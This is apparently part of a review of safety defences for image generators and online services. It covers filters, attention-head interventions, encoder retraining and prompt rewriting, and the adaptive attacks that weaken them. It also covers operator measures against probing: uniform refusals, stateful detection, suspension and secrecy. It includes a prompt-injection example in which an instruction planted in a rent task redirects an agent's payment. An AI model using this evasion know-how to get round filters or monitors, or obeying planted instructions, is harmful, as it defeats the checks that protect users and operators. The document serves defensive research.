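An ordinary input filter processes the prompt separately from the generator, so it can misclassify a request that the generator interprets correctly. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the output of the generator's own text encoder, which turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The encoder also adds an end marker. In Stable Diffusion's encoder, the marker's embedding draws on every word before it, so it serves as a summary of the prompt. SafeGuider passes this summary to a small neural network, trained on about 16,000 ordinary and hostile prompts, which scores how safe the prompt is.

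SafeGuider sends a prompt with a good score to the generator unchanged. It removes words from any other prompt until the prompt scores as safe but still resembles the original, then generates a sanitised image from what remains rather than refusing the request.

On fixed sets of attack prompts, at most 5.48% got past the filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model. In the adaptive test, the attacker was assumed to have the generator's weights and full knowledge of the defence. An attack counted as successful if the prompt passed the filter and produced nudity. The highest success rate was 1.84%, compared with 0.46% for the same prompts before adaptation. These percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, which would mean that adaptation raised the number of successes from one to about four. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.84% rate runs from about 0.5% to 4.6%, and it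 does not account for the possibility of a better attack.

Qi and colleagues explain the low rate by a conflict between the attacker's two goals. The attacker needs embeddings that make the generator produce a nude picture but that the filter doesn't classify as nudity. Because the filter and the generator share an encoder, embeddings that pass the filter also tend not to produce nudity.

Their measurements fit this explanation. When the attack targeted only evasion, 7.34% of prompts passed the filter, but only 13.33% of those produced nudity, for an overall success rate of 0.98%. The 1.84% came from an attack that gave the two goals equal weight.

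### When the conflict disappears

The argument holds only if the filter can recognise every meaning the generator might act on. It fails when the generator adds prohibited content that the prompt never mentioned.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied prompts that are harmless as text but lead the generator to draw something prohibited. They compared the generator's internal state at each step with its state when drawing an openly violent scene. Early on, the harmless-sounding prompts produced states like those of harmless prompts, but partway through denoising the states moved towards those of the violent scene. An attacker using such a prompt doesn't need to disguise it from an input filter, because the prohibited meaning emerges after the filter has run.

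The team also tested SafeGuider on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with these prompts, with plain ones from I2P, and with prompts from the automated attacks MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity.

| Prompts | No defence | With SafeGuider | Share of the original rate that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 45% | 7% | 16% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73% | 9% | 12% |
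| Ring-A-Bell | 94% | 22% | 23% |
| Harmless-sounding | 98% | 37% | 38% |

SafeGuider did worst on the harmless-sounding prompts, as expected from the weakness in the argument. The gap did not appear for violence, where 11% of the harmless-sounding prompts and 10% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts produced a violent picture. The nudity detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies, so some of the pictures behind the 37% figure would be acceptable on many services.

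These rates include prompts that the filter caught but that still produced nudity after editing. Such prompts probably account for most of the 22% for Ring-A-Bell, since Qi and colleagues found that almost none of that attack's sexual prompts passed the filter. Their 1.84% figure leaves out pictures drawn from edited prompts. On the prompts they used for the adaptive test, before adaptation, SafeGuider removed about 83% of the nudity that the undefended generator produced, so an attacker might get a prohibited picture without passing the filter. An operator could prevent this by refusing flagged prompts, but then users whose prompts were flagged by mistake would get no picture.

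SafeGuider's filter scores only the summary embedding, while the generator uses the embeddings of all the words. Qi and colleagues could defeat the filter by altering the summary embedding directly, but they could not turn the altered embeddings back into a written prompt, so a user of a hosted service could not send them. Their search for written prompts with a similar effect mostly failed, though a better search might find more.

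An attacker who knew everything about SafeGuider succeeded on fewer than 2% of prompts, while prompts written without any knowledge of it produced nudity 37% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that an attacker's knowledge of a defence does not reliably predict how strong the attack will be.

### Changing the generator or what reaches it

Defences that act during image generation can respond to content that an input filter would miss, and several do this without retraining the whole generator.

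*PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places learned lists of numbers, which don't correspond to words, in front of the prompt's embeddings. The researchers trained them on 572 pairs of a hostile prompt and a safe version written by a language model, so that the generator would treat the hostile prompt more like the safe one. To limit the effect on ordinary users' prompts, a second network called a gate estimates how harmful each prompt is on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies the added numbers by that estimate, so a prompt that scores 0 is left alone.

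On fixed prompts, PromptSafe reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 38.19% to 2.36%, averaged over four categories. It had little effect on how well pictures of ordinary subjects matched their prompts. Their CLIP score, a separate model's rating of the match between picture and text (higher is better), fell from 26.56 to 26.30.

Two white-box attacks weakened the defence. Before the attacks, 6.25% of the pictures generated with the tested version were unsafe. One attack interfered with the training of the added numbers and raised this share to 9.13%. The other misled the gate, which raised the share to 11.00% and cut the gate's accuracy on hostile prompts from 99% to 70%.

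Both attacks alter numbers inside the system, so someone who can only send prompts to a hosted service could not carry them out as described. But neither attack included a search for written prompts that would produce a prohibited picture. The 11.00% could therefore be too high or too low for a hosted service. PromptSafe also did well against prompts from two other published attacks, but those attacks succeeded on fewer than one in seven prompts even with no defence, so they were a weak test.

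The defence that Huang and colleagues propose, AEGIS, acts on *attention heads*, small components that control which parts of the prompt and the developing picture influence one another. For violent content, the team found that about 10% of the heads they examined accounted for nearly 70% of the measured importance. AEGIS compares the output of each important head, *v*, with the output *a* that the same head gives for a plain description of the prohibited subject. It then pushes the first away from the second:

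*v*′ = *v* − *αω*‖*v*‖*â*

*â* is the direction of *a*, ‖*v*‖ is the size of the head's output and *α* sets the strength of the push. The factor *ω* rises from 0 to 1 as the two outputs become more similar. In the researchers' settings, *ω* reaches 1 at a similarity of only 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction. AEGIS therefore works almost like an on/off switch, although the researchers describe its response as adaptive.

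On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AEGIS reduced nudity from 98% to 3% for harmless-sounding prompts and from 94% to 9% for Ring-A-Bell. In the white-box test, the attacker knew which heads AEGIS monitored and tried to avoid activating them. The attack reduced their activation, but the share of prohibited pictures stayed near zero.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the heads AEGIS identified are essential for drawing prohibited content. But a weak attack could have produced the same result. Their attacker could change only a small part of each prompt, and tried to avoid the heads while staying close to the original wording. Neither aim directly rewards producing a prohibited picture. As the attack got better at avoiding the heads, its prompts drifted further from the originals, so they may have lost the prohibited meaning. Running the altered prompts with AEGIS switched off would show whether they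 could still produce prohibited pictures.

Some of AEGIS's advantage over rival defences also comes from its training data. The team selected the heads using 60 prompts for each subject, made by the same method as the harmless-sounding test prompts. When they trained AdvUnlearn, an older defence, on this kind of data, its rate for nudity fell from 17% to zero and its image quality improved, though AEGIS still did better on violence.

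AEGIS was much less effective on FLUX.1, a newer generator with a different design, although it still beat the four alternatives tested there. With AEGIS, 40% of the harmless-sounding prompts and 48% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts still produced nudity, compared with 85% and 86% without it.

*TEA* (Text Encoder Alignment; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes only the text encoder. It trains the encoder on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with and without the prohibited subject. A separate network learns to distinguish the two groups by their embeddings, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second training goal keeps the embeddings of the harmless prompts close to their original values, to protect ordinary use.

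The researchers derive a limit on how often the prohibited subject can still appear:

*R*c ≤ *R*h + *d*/2

*R*c is the chance that a prompt about the prohibited subject produces an image of it, and *R*h is the chance that a harmless prompt does. *d* measures how well the best classifier in a chosen family can separate the two groups of embeddings. It equals twice the difference between the shares of the two groups that this classifier flags. If the classifier flagged 60% of one group and 50% of the other, *d* would be 0.2, and *R*c could exceed *R*h by at most 10 percentage points.

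This is a sound reason to train the encoder this way, but it doesn't guarantee safety against an adaptive attacker. The limit applies to an average over a given collection of prompts, while an attacker looks for exceptions. It also helps only if *R*h is close to zero, and harmless-sounding prompts that produce nudity break that condition. The generator is also unchanged, so it can still draw the prohibited subject if it receives the right embeddings.

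Farashah and colleagues report that TEA resisted black-box and white-box attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 better than the other methods they compared. They also report that it had the lowest attack success rate on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and preserved the quality of ordinary pictures. TEA trains in seconds and adds no time to each request.

Preserving quality would be a real improvement for this type of defence. AdvUnlearn also retrains the text encoder. When Huang and colleagues tested the standard version, it reduced nudity on Ring-A-Bell prompts from 94% to 1%, but it also lowered the CLIP score for ordinary pictures from 30.85 to 28.80, a much larger drop than PromptSafe's.

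### Rewriting the prompt

A company that builds an app on somebody else's image service can't retrain the encoder or adjust attention heads, but it can change the prompt. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for such companies. When a nudity detector flags a picture, DiSCO tries adding different words to the end of the prompt and makes a rough picture from each version. It keeps the versions whose pictures look most like 25 safe examples and least like 25 unsafe ones, all made by the same system and labelled in advance by people.

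DiSCO reduced the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8% in tests using published prompts from four earlier attacks, on generators with and without other defences. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 without other defences, the rate fell from 67.1% to 46.2%, and on Flux from 40.7% to 22.1%. The prompts did not target DiSCO, so these results don't show whether it would hold against an attacker who knows about it.

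The same detector is used to trigger DiSCO and to measure whether it has worked. An operator who withheld every flagged picture would therefore score 0% on this test without rewriting anything. Prohibited pictures that the detector misses never trigger a rewrite, so DiSCO gives no protection against them. Its main benefit is that some people get a usable picture where an output filter would give them nothing. The results are good for that purpose, particularly if the operator also checks the second picture and withholds it when necessary.

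This benefit takes a lot of computation. With the default settings, one rewrite requires 180 rough pictures of four steps each, or 720 steps in total, about as many as 14 ordinary pictures of 50 steps. The operator can store and reuse a successful rewrite, but an attacker who keeps changing the prompt will trigger a new search each time. The long delay would also reveal that the detector had flagged the first picture.

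### What protection costs legitimate users

A defence can score well on safety by ruining the generator's pictures. When Huang and colleagues applied their intervention to randomly chosen attention heads, the detector found almost no nudity, but the generator had mostly stopped producing recognisable pictures. Its FID, a standard measure that compares generated pictures with real photographs, rose from about 69 to 260 (lower is better).

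Usually the loss is more gradual. Jing and colleagues trained nine versions of PromptSafe with different weights on safety. The version with the least weight produced unsafe pictures for 66.5% of sexual prompts and had a CLIP score of 26.33. The two with the most weight reduced that rate to 1.0%, but their CLIP scores fell to about 20 or 21. The researchers recommend a setting in between, with 6% to 7% unsafe pictures and a score of about 24.3. The gate then recovers much of the lost quality by leaving most ordinary prompts alone, although it misclassified 7% of them.

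Input filters also have to balance blocking harmful prompts against letting ordinary ones through. In tests by Qi and colleagues, GuardT2I stopped about three-quarters of the sexual prompts from I2P, but it also blocked between 48% and 73% of ordinary photo captions. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 1% of the captions but missed 91% of the sexual prompts. SafeGuider did far better, wrongly flagging 0.70% of captions in one collection and 0.15% in another. When it flagged a caption, the user still received a picture, made from an edited prompt.

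Photo captions are easy cases, though. If SafeGuider flagged the nurse's request for her leaflet illustration, it might remove the words she needed. Huang and colleagues tested permitted prompts that resemble prohibited ones, such as one for a shop mannequin in beige underwear, but they used only five for nudity and five for violence. Pictures made with AEGIS matched these prompts better than pictures from the undefended generator. There is no obvious reason why a safety measure would improve the match, so with ten prompts the difference may well be due to chance.

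Even a modest rise in over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose an operator lets a chat model refuse requests before they reach the generator. The share of prohibited requests that produce a prohibited picture might fall from 5% to 3%, while the share of permitted requests refused rises from 6% to 14%.

If 1% of 100,000 requests were prohibited, the added refusals would prevent 20 prohibited pictures and turn away 7,920 legitimate requests. An operator who measured these rates on test prompts would probably overestimate the number of wrongful refusals, because test prompts are usually harder than everyday ones.

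### Do other teams get the same results?

Researchers who build a defence usually have more reason to show that it works than to find an attack that breaks it. Tests by other teams are therefore valuable, even when those teams are promoting a rival defence.

SafeGuider has at least two such tests. Jing and colleagues found that 11.44% of sexual prompts still produced an unsafe picture with SafeGuider, compared with 72.64% without it. Huang and colleagues measured a fall from 45% to 7% on their I2P prompts. Both are reductions of about 84%, close to the 83% that Qi and colleagues reported for nudity in the pictures. This agreement is reassuring about SafeGuider's performance on plain prompts, but neither team repeated the adaptive test, so their results don't confirm the 1.84%.

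The teams agree much less about SafeGen, an older defence that modifies the generator's attention layers. All three tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with sexual prompts from I2P. Qi and colleagues found that 54% of the prompts succeeded, Huang and colleagues 16%, and Jing and colleagues 2.5%. The teams selected different prompts and did not all use the same detector or make the same number of pictures per prompt. These choices changed the result by a factor of more than 20, which is larger than most of the differences between defences, so comparing success rates from different papers is close to meaningless.

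ESD, an early form of concept erasure, has consistently performed badly. Using Ring-A-Bell prompts, Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 85% and Huang and colleagues measured 96%, about the same as with no defence. Erasing a concept can therefore fail almost completely, although the MIND study found that model-level defences held up better than filters. Both teams used prompts from a published attack and did not need to build a new one against ESD.

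## Can an operator make probing less useful, or detect it?

Profiling does little to weaken a defence that holds even when the attacker knows exactly how it works. Few services can rely on such defences alone, so operators can also make each failed request less informative and look for users who send a suspicious series of requests. These two measures support each other, because an attacker who learns less from each failure needs more attempts, and every attempt adds to the record that might reveal the attack.

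### Giving every refusal the same message

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) make several recommendations for protecting language models with more than one layer of defence, and most of them apply to image services too. One is to make refusals look similar whichever layer caused them. A filter's fixed message is easy to tell apart from a refusal the model wrote, so they suggest that the main model could write both. An image service would then send the same kind of message for a blocked prompt and a withheld picture, and return the same status code for each.

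A uniform refusal message takes little computing, but it gives honest users less help. If the input filter blocked the nurse's request for a leaflet illustration, she should reword it. If the output filter withheld one unlucky picture, the same prompt may work on a second try. With a uniform message she has to try both, and her extra attempts make her look more like someone probing the service. An operator could attach a random reference number to each refusal so that support staff can look up the cause. This is slower for her than an error code, but it also slows an attacker, who would have to ask a person about each failure.

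Wording every refusal the same way can't hide that the system has returned a sanitised image instead of refusing, because the user sees the picture. In OpenAI's tests of the Sunburst model in Images 2.5, only 21.9% of hostile prompts ended in a block, so the wording of refusals would have mattered in about a fifth of cases. The share was much higher for sexual content, at 89.1%.

Uniform messages are more likely to slow an adaptive attacker than to stop one, because the user still learns that the request failed, and that can be enough. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who split a prohibited task for a language model into parts that look harmless. An attacker who learned only from whether the service allowed each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. MIND, the profiling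 attack on image generators, also kept most of its success when it received only yes-or-no signals.

### Hiding the delay

A quick refusal suggests that an input filter blocked the request. To remove this clue, McKenzie and colleagues recommend running a request through every stage even after an early one has flagged it. A chatbot would then generate an answer that nobody reads. An image service would have to generate a picture for every blocked prompt, because its output filter would otherwise have nothing to check. If the input filter blocked 2% of requests, a service delivering four billion images a week would have to make about 80 million more that nobody received. Attackers could increase the operator's costs by sending prompts that they knew the filter would block.

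Running the generator to disguise a delay could also be illegal. In Britain, making a sexual image of a child is an offence even if nobody else sees it, and the operator could be making such images from requests it had already identified as seeking them.

It takes less compute to finish the checks on the prompt, skip the generator, and hold the refusal until a picture would normally have been ready. The delay has to vary with the load on the service, as real delays do. Adding a small random delay isn't enough, because an attacker can repeat the request and average out the variation. But every honest user whose prompt is blocked would then wait for a refusal that the service could have sent at once. An operator could delay refusals only for accounts with several recent blocks, but those users could tell from the change in timing that the operator suspected them.

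### Restricting access to the filters

An attacker with a copy of a filter can study it without querying the service. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to tightly control access to their filters, and not to offer them, or similar ones, as downloadable models or public moderation services. They also suggest building filters from private training data or an unpublished model, so that the filters differ from anything an attacker can download.

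Removing a public filter would harm the people who rely on it. Small developers use OpenAI's free moderation filter to protect their own products, and outside researchers can measure its mistakes. An operator can avoid some of this harm by publishing one filter and using another on its own service, but then it has to maintain both. Using separate filters also helps less if both were trained on the same examples, since they may make the same mistakes.

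### Can a refusal explain itself safely?

The closest measurements of what refusal messages reveal come from *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The study tested a guardrail that approves or rejects each action an agent proposes. In one example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice, but an attacker has added an instruction to pay someone else. If the guardrail rejects the payment without explanation, the agent may also abandon the legitimate rent change. If it explains which evidence would have justified the new recipient, the attacker can try to fake that evidence.

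The researchers compared a fixed message with two kinds of explanation. The first kind followed rules they wrote on what the guardrail could reveal. The second also used written guidance that the guardrail learned through repeated contests with an attacker that read its messages and adapted. The attacker in the final test could also read every message.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Legitimate tasks finished during attacks | Legitimate tasks finished without an attack |
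|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations, hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Explanations, learned guidance | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Explanations based on the hand-written rules raised attack success by 9 percentage points but raised the share of legitimate tasks the agent finished by only 1.5 points. With 474 test scenarios, and treating the results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in attack success is about 3 to 15 points. Compared with the fixed message, learned explanations raised the share of legitimate tasks the agent finished under attack by 9.8 points with almost no loss of security, as the 0.8-point difference in attack success is about four scenarios.

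The learned guardrail had also learned to make better decisions, so the messages alone may not explain the improvement. Man and colleagues separated the two effects in a test with a stronger guardrail model. With learned decisions and a fixed message, the attack success rate was 22.6% and the completion rate for legitimate tasks was 60.1%. Adding the learned messages raised the completion rate to 86.1%, while attack success stayed about the same, at 22.1%. This supports their claim that the messages help, although they trained each version of the guardrail only once.

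These results may not carry over to image services. In these comparisons, the attacker was a third party interfering with an honest user's task. The guardrail had a protected copy of the user's request, so it could help the agent return to that request without helping the attacker. On an image service, the attacker is the person making the request, so any advice on how to succeed goes to them. The researchers also tested their guardrail against dishonest users, but they didn't compare silence with explanation there.

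One of their hand-written rules is still useful for images. A message should not suggest a remedy that an attacker could use just by making a false claim. If a refusal told the nurse that the service allows nudity for medical purposes, anyone could claim a medical purpose. The service could instead point her to its published rules and offer a human review, or give hospitals verified accounts with different settings. These options take more staff time than an automatic explanation, and the nurse would have to wait.

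### Detecting a series of requests

Any single request in a profiling attack may look harmless. *Stateful detection* means spotting an attack from a user's sequence of requests instead of judging each request alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it for image classifiers, where attackers make many small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it. Their detector works as follows:

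1. It stores each user's recent images as short lists of numbers, produced by a neural network that gives similar pictures similar numbers.
2. When a new image *x* arrives, it finds the 50 most similar images in that user's history and calculates the average distance *D* = (1/50) Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖, where *E* turns an image into its list of numbers.
3. If *D* is below a threshold, the new image belongs to a dense cluster and the detector flags it.
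4. The service can then clear the history and ban the user, either immediately or after a random number of further requests, so that the attacker can't tell which one raised the alarm.

The researchers tested two existing attacks on a standard collection of small images. Both eventually succeeded, but they triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections per success. An attacker who lost an account at every detection would need that many accounts. The detector flagged one in every 51 requests, the highest rate its design allows, because it needs 50 earlier images for comparison.

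This detector is too slow to catch many attacks on image generators. MIND averaged about 14 attempts per request with its profiler and 25 without it, so it would often have obtained a picture before the detector had enough history to flag anything. An operator would also have to adapt the method to compare prompts, or the pictures made from them, instead of uploaded images.

*AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a faster detector, also for classifiers. It compares each new image with a history shared by all users and needs only one sufficiently similar earlier image to detect an attack, so an attacker can't evade it by switching accounts. Across seven attacks and five image collections, it detected 97% of attacks within three requests and 99% within five. It also remained effective in tests where the attacker knew how it worked.

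In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average attack success rate against two earlier detectors with shared histories rose from 1% to 87% and from 5% to 86% when the attacks adapted, though the two sets of tests used different mixes of attacks and images. AdvQDet kept the rate at zero in both sets. Its main results don't include a false-alarm rate, so they don't show how many ordinary users it would flag.

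Storage would be affordable. Each image takes 2,048 bytes, so a week's history of four billion images would need about 8 terabytes. Searching that history is harder. The researchers compared an image with one million stored images in about 8 milliseconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, comparing one new image with four billion would take more than half a minute, so a large service would need either a shorter history or an index that limits each search to the most promising part of the history.

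AdvQDet can respond to a suspicious image by repeating its answer to the earlier image it resembles, so the attacker learns nothing new. An image service could do the same with refusals, so that resending a blocked prompt never produced a different result. It couldn't do this with successful requests, because people often resend a prompt to get a different picture.

### Telling an attacker from an artist

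These detectors assume that ordinary users send images that differ from one another. Chen and colleagues set their detector to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, but they measured this rate on unrelated pictures in random order. People who make pictures often request variations of the same image. An illustrator may ask for a lighthouse and a boat, then the same scene at dusk, then the same scene with the boat further left.

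*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) measured this habit in two collections of logs, Midjourney and DiffusionDB. It counted prompts from the same user within 30 minutes of each other as one session. The average session had 10.25 prompts in one collection and 13.71 in the other, compared with about two queries in a web search session. The higher average is close to MIND's 14 attempts per request, so neither the number of requests nor their similarity is enough to identify an attacker.

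A looser threshold would flag fewer artists but miss more attackers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how well a general class of these detectors can perform. Lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers the highest detection rate they can reach. Attackers can exploit this by varying their requests more, although they may learn less about the filter if the requests differ too much.

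Another problem with a shared history is that unrelated people often submit similar prompts. Thousands of users may copy a popular prompt on the same day, and a detector that looked only at similarity would treat them as one attacker.

Combining similarity with other evidence helps. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI coding agents that scores how suspicious each request is, then groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model examines the most suspicious ones together. An image service could use earlier blocked requests as evidence in the same way. The illustrator's twenty lighthouse requests would form a dense group with nothing suspicious in it, but twenty variations on a blocked request for a fake nude would stand out.

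In simulated traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor detected between 81% and 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A second monitor, which judged each conversation separately, detected 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, detection fell to 65.8% for the first monitor and 55% for the second, and the false-alarm rate was 1.47%. Real services probably have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic.

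Monitoring by account remains weak against attackers who use several accounts. Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on attackers whose accounts the service couldn't link, and none stopped the attacks while keeping false blocks within the researchers' limits. The result is less discouraging for images, because those attackers asked for parts that were harmless on their own. A fake nude is prohibited as a whole, so an output filter can still catch it whichever account asks for it. But attackers with several accounts can share what they learn about the filters while keeping each account's history short.

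### How false alarms accumulate

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. In an invented example, a service has a million active accounts in a week, and 100 of them are probing its defences. A detector flags 90% of the probing accounts and 0.1% of the others. That is 90 probing accounts and about 1,000 others, so only 8.3% of its flags are correct.

In general, if a share π of accounts are probing, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

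π*d* ÷ [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*].

The table applies this to the same million accounts at different error rates. The last row uses the rates that Brown and colleagues measured in their harder test. They counted attacks and conversations instead of accounts, so that row is only an illustration.

| Probing accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
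| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 65.8% | 1.47% | 66 | 14,699 | 0.4% |

Catching every attacker would barely change these shares. Reducing false alarms matters much more, because almost all the accounts are honest.

The errors also build up over time. If each honest account had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag every week, about 5% of honest accounts, or 50,000, would receive at least one in a year. In practice, the errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as illustrators who revise their work and nurses who need medical pictures. If the 0.1% chance applied to each request instead, someone who sent 100 requests a week would have about a 10% chance of a false flag each week.

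A detector with these error rates can still be useful if people review the accounts it flags. At five minutes each, the 1,090 flags in the first example would take reviewers about 91 hours a week. That would be a small amount of work for a large company, and one in twelve of the accounts reviewed would be probing, compared with one in ten thousand of all accounts. Banning every flagged account automatically would ban eleven honest users for each attacker.

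### Suspending accounts and reviewing them later

OpenAI combines automated flags with human review when it checks past conversations for biological misuse, which can lead to suspension. It also reports broader monitoring during and after requests, but doesn't say whether it looks for people testing the filters.

Reviewing requests later gives an attacker less feedback than blocking them immediately. Someone who loses an account three days after sending 40 requests can't easily tell which ones led to the ban. But because review comes so late, it can only supplement the filters.

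A suspension rule also gives an operator a reason to reveal less in its refusals. Suppose a service suspended any account after 20 blocked requests in a day. An attack that needed 14 attempts would often finish in time, but if less informative refusals raised that number to 25, the attacker would often lose the account first. The suspension matters less if the attacker can quickly open another account. Requiring a phone number or payment card makes that harder, but it also excludes some honest people and makes the rest easier to identify.

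A false suspension does more harm than a false block, so an operator should require stronger evidence to suspend an account than to block a request. The operator can slow an account down or ask a reviewer to look at it before suspending it. The nurse would also need a way to appeal, and a reviewer who could see what she had been trying to make.

### The cost in privacy

An operator has to store users' requests to recognise a pattern across them. Prompts and uploaded photographs can reveal details about a user's health, sexuality, politics or children, and a theft of the stored history would expose those details. Chen and colleagues warn that storing requests for longer than necessary creates privacy risks, which is one reason their detector stores lists of numbers instead of full images.

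This reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. The numbers are useful because comparing them identifies similar pictures, so anyone who has them can still tell that two users asked for similar things. A monitor like that of Brown and colleagues also needs the original text, at least for suspicious requests, because a language model has to read it. A human reviewer would need the text too.

Choosing how long to keep the history involves a similar compromise. If the service deletes everything after a day, a patient attacker can spread the attempts over a week, but keeping everything for a year means storing far more data about honest users. An operator could keep blocked requests for longer than ordinary ones, though many of the blocked requests would come from people like the nurse. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 doesn't give a retention period.

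### Should operators keep their defences secret?

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret, because its owner can replace it. Security engineers now apply this idea, known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, far beyond cryptography. By this principle, an image service is badly designed if it is safe only while nobody knows which filters it uses.

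The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because a filter has no key. A good cipher protects every message equally well, but a filter makes mistakes on particular requests, and anyone who learns which ones can use them until the operator retrains it. Hiding the filter's exact scores and thresholds takes little effort and makes those mistakes harder to find. If this forces an attacker to make 25 attempts instead of 14, the operator has 11 more chances to notice.

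However, secrecy can fail without the operator knowing, because attackers can infer parts of the design from the service's responses and staff can leak it. Publishing the design also lets other people find faults before attackers do. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes both attacks and defences, on the grounds that the benefit to the research community outweighs the added risk. Regulators and customers also need some information to judge whether a provider has taken reasonable precautions.

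An operator can get some of these benefits without publishing everything. Brown and colleagues gave six testers two months to test their monitor and let them see its internal scores and groupings. The testers found that some attacks escaped detection because they ended up in different groups, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. Ordinary users would have had trouble finding the cause of either problem from outside.

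An operator has good reason to publish the kinds of defence it uses, the rules they enforce, how often they fail and how users can appeal, as OpenAI's system cards do in part. It can reasonably withhold live filter scores and the exact thresholds and conditions for suspension, because these help attackers more than they help the public. It should still give them to trusted testers, whose results would show how much the service depends on keeping these details secret, which it may not be able to do.
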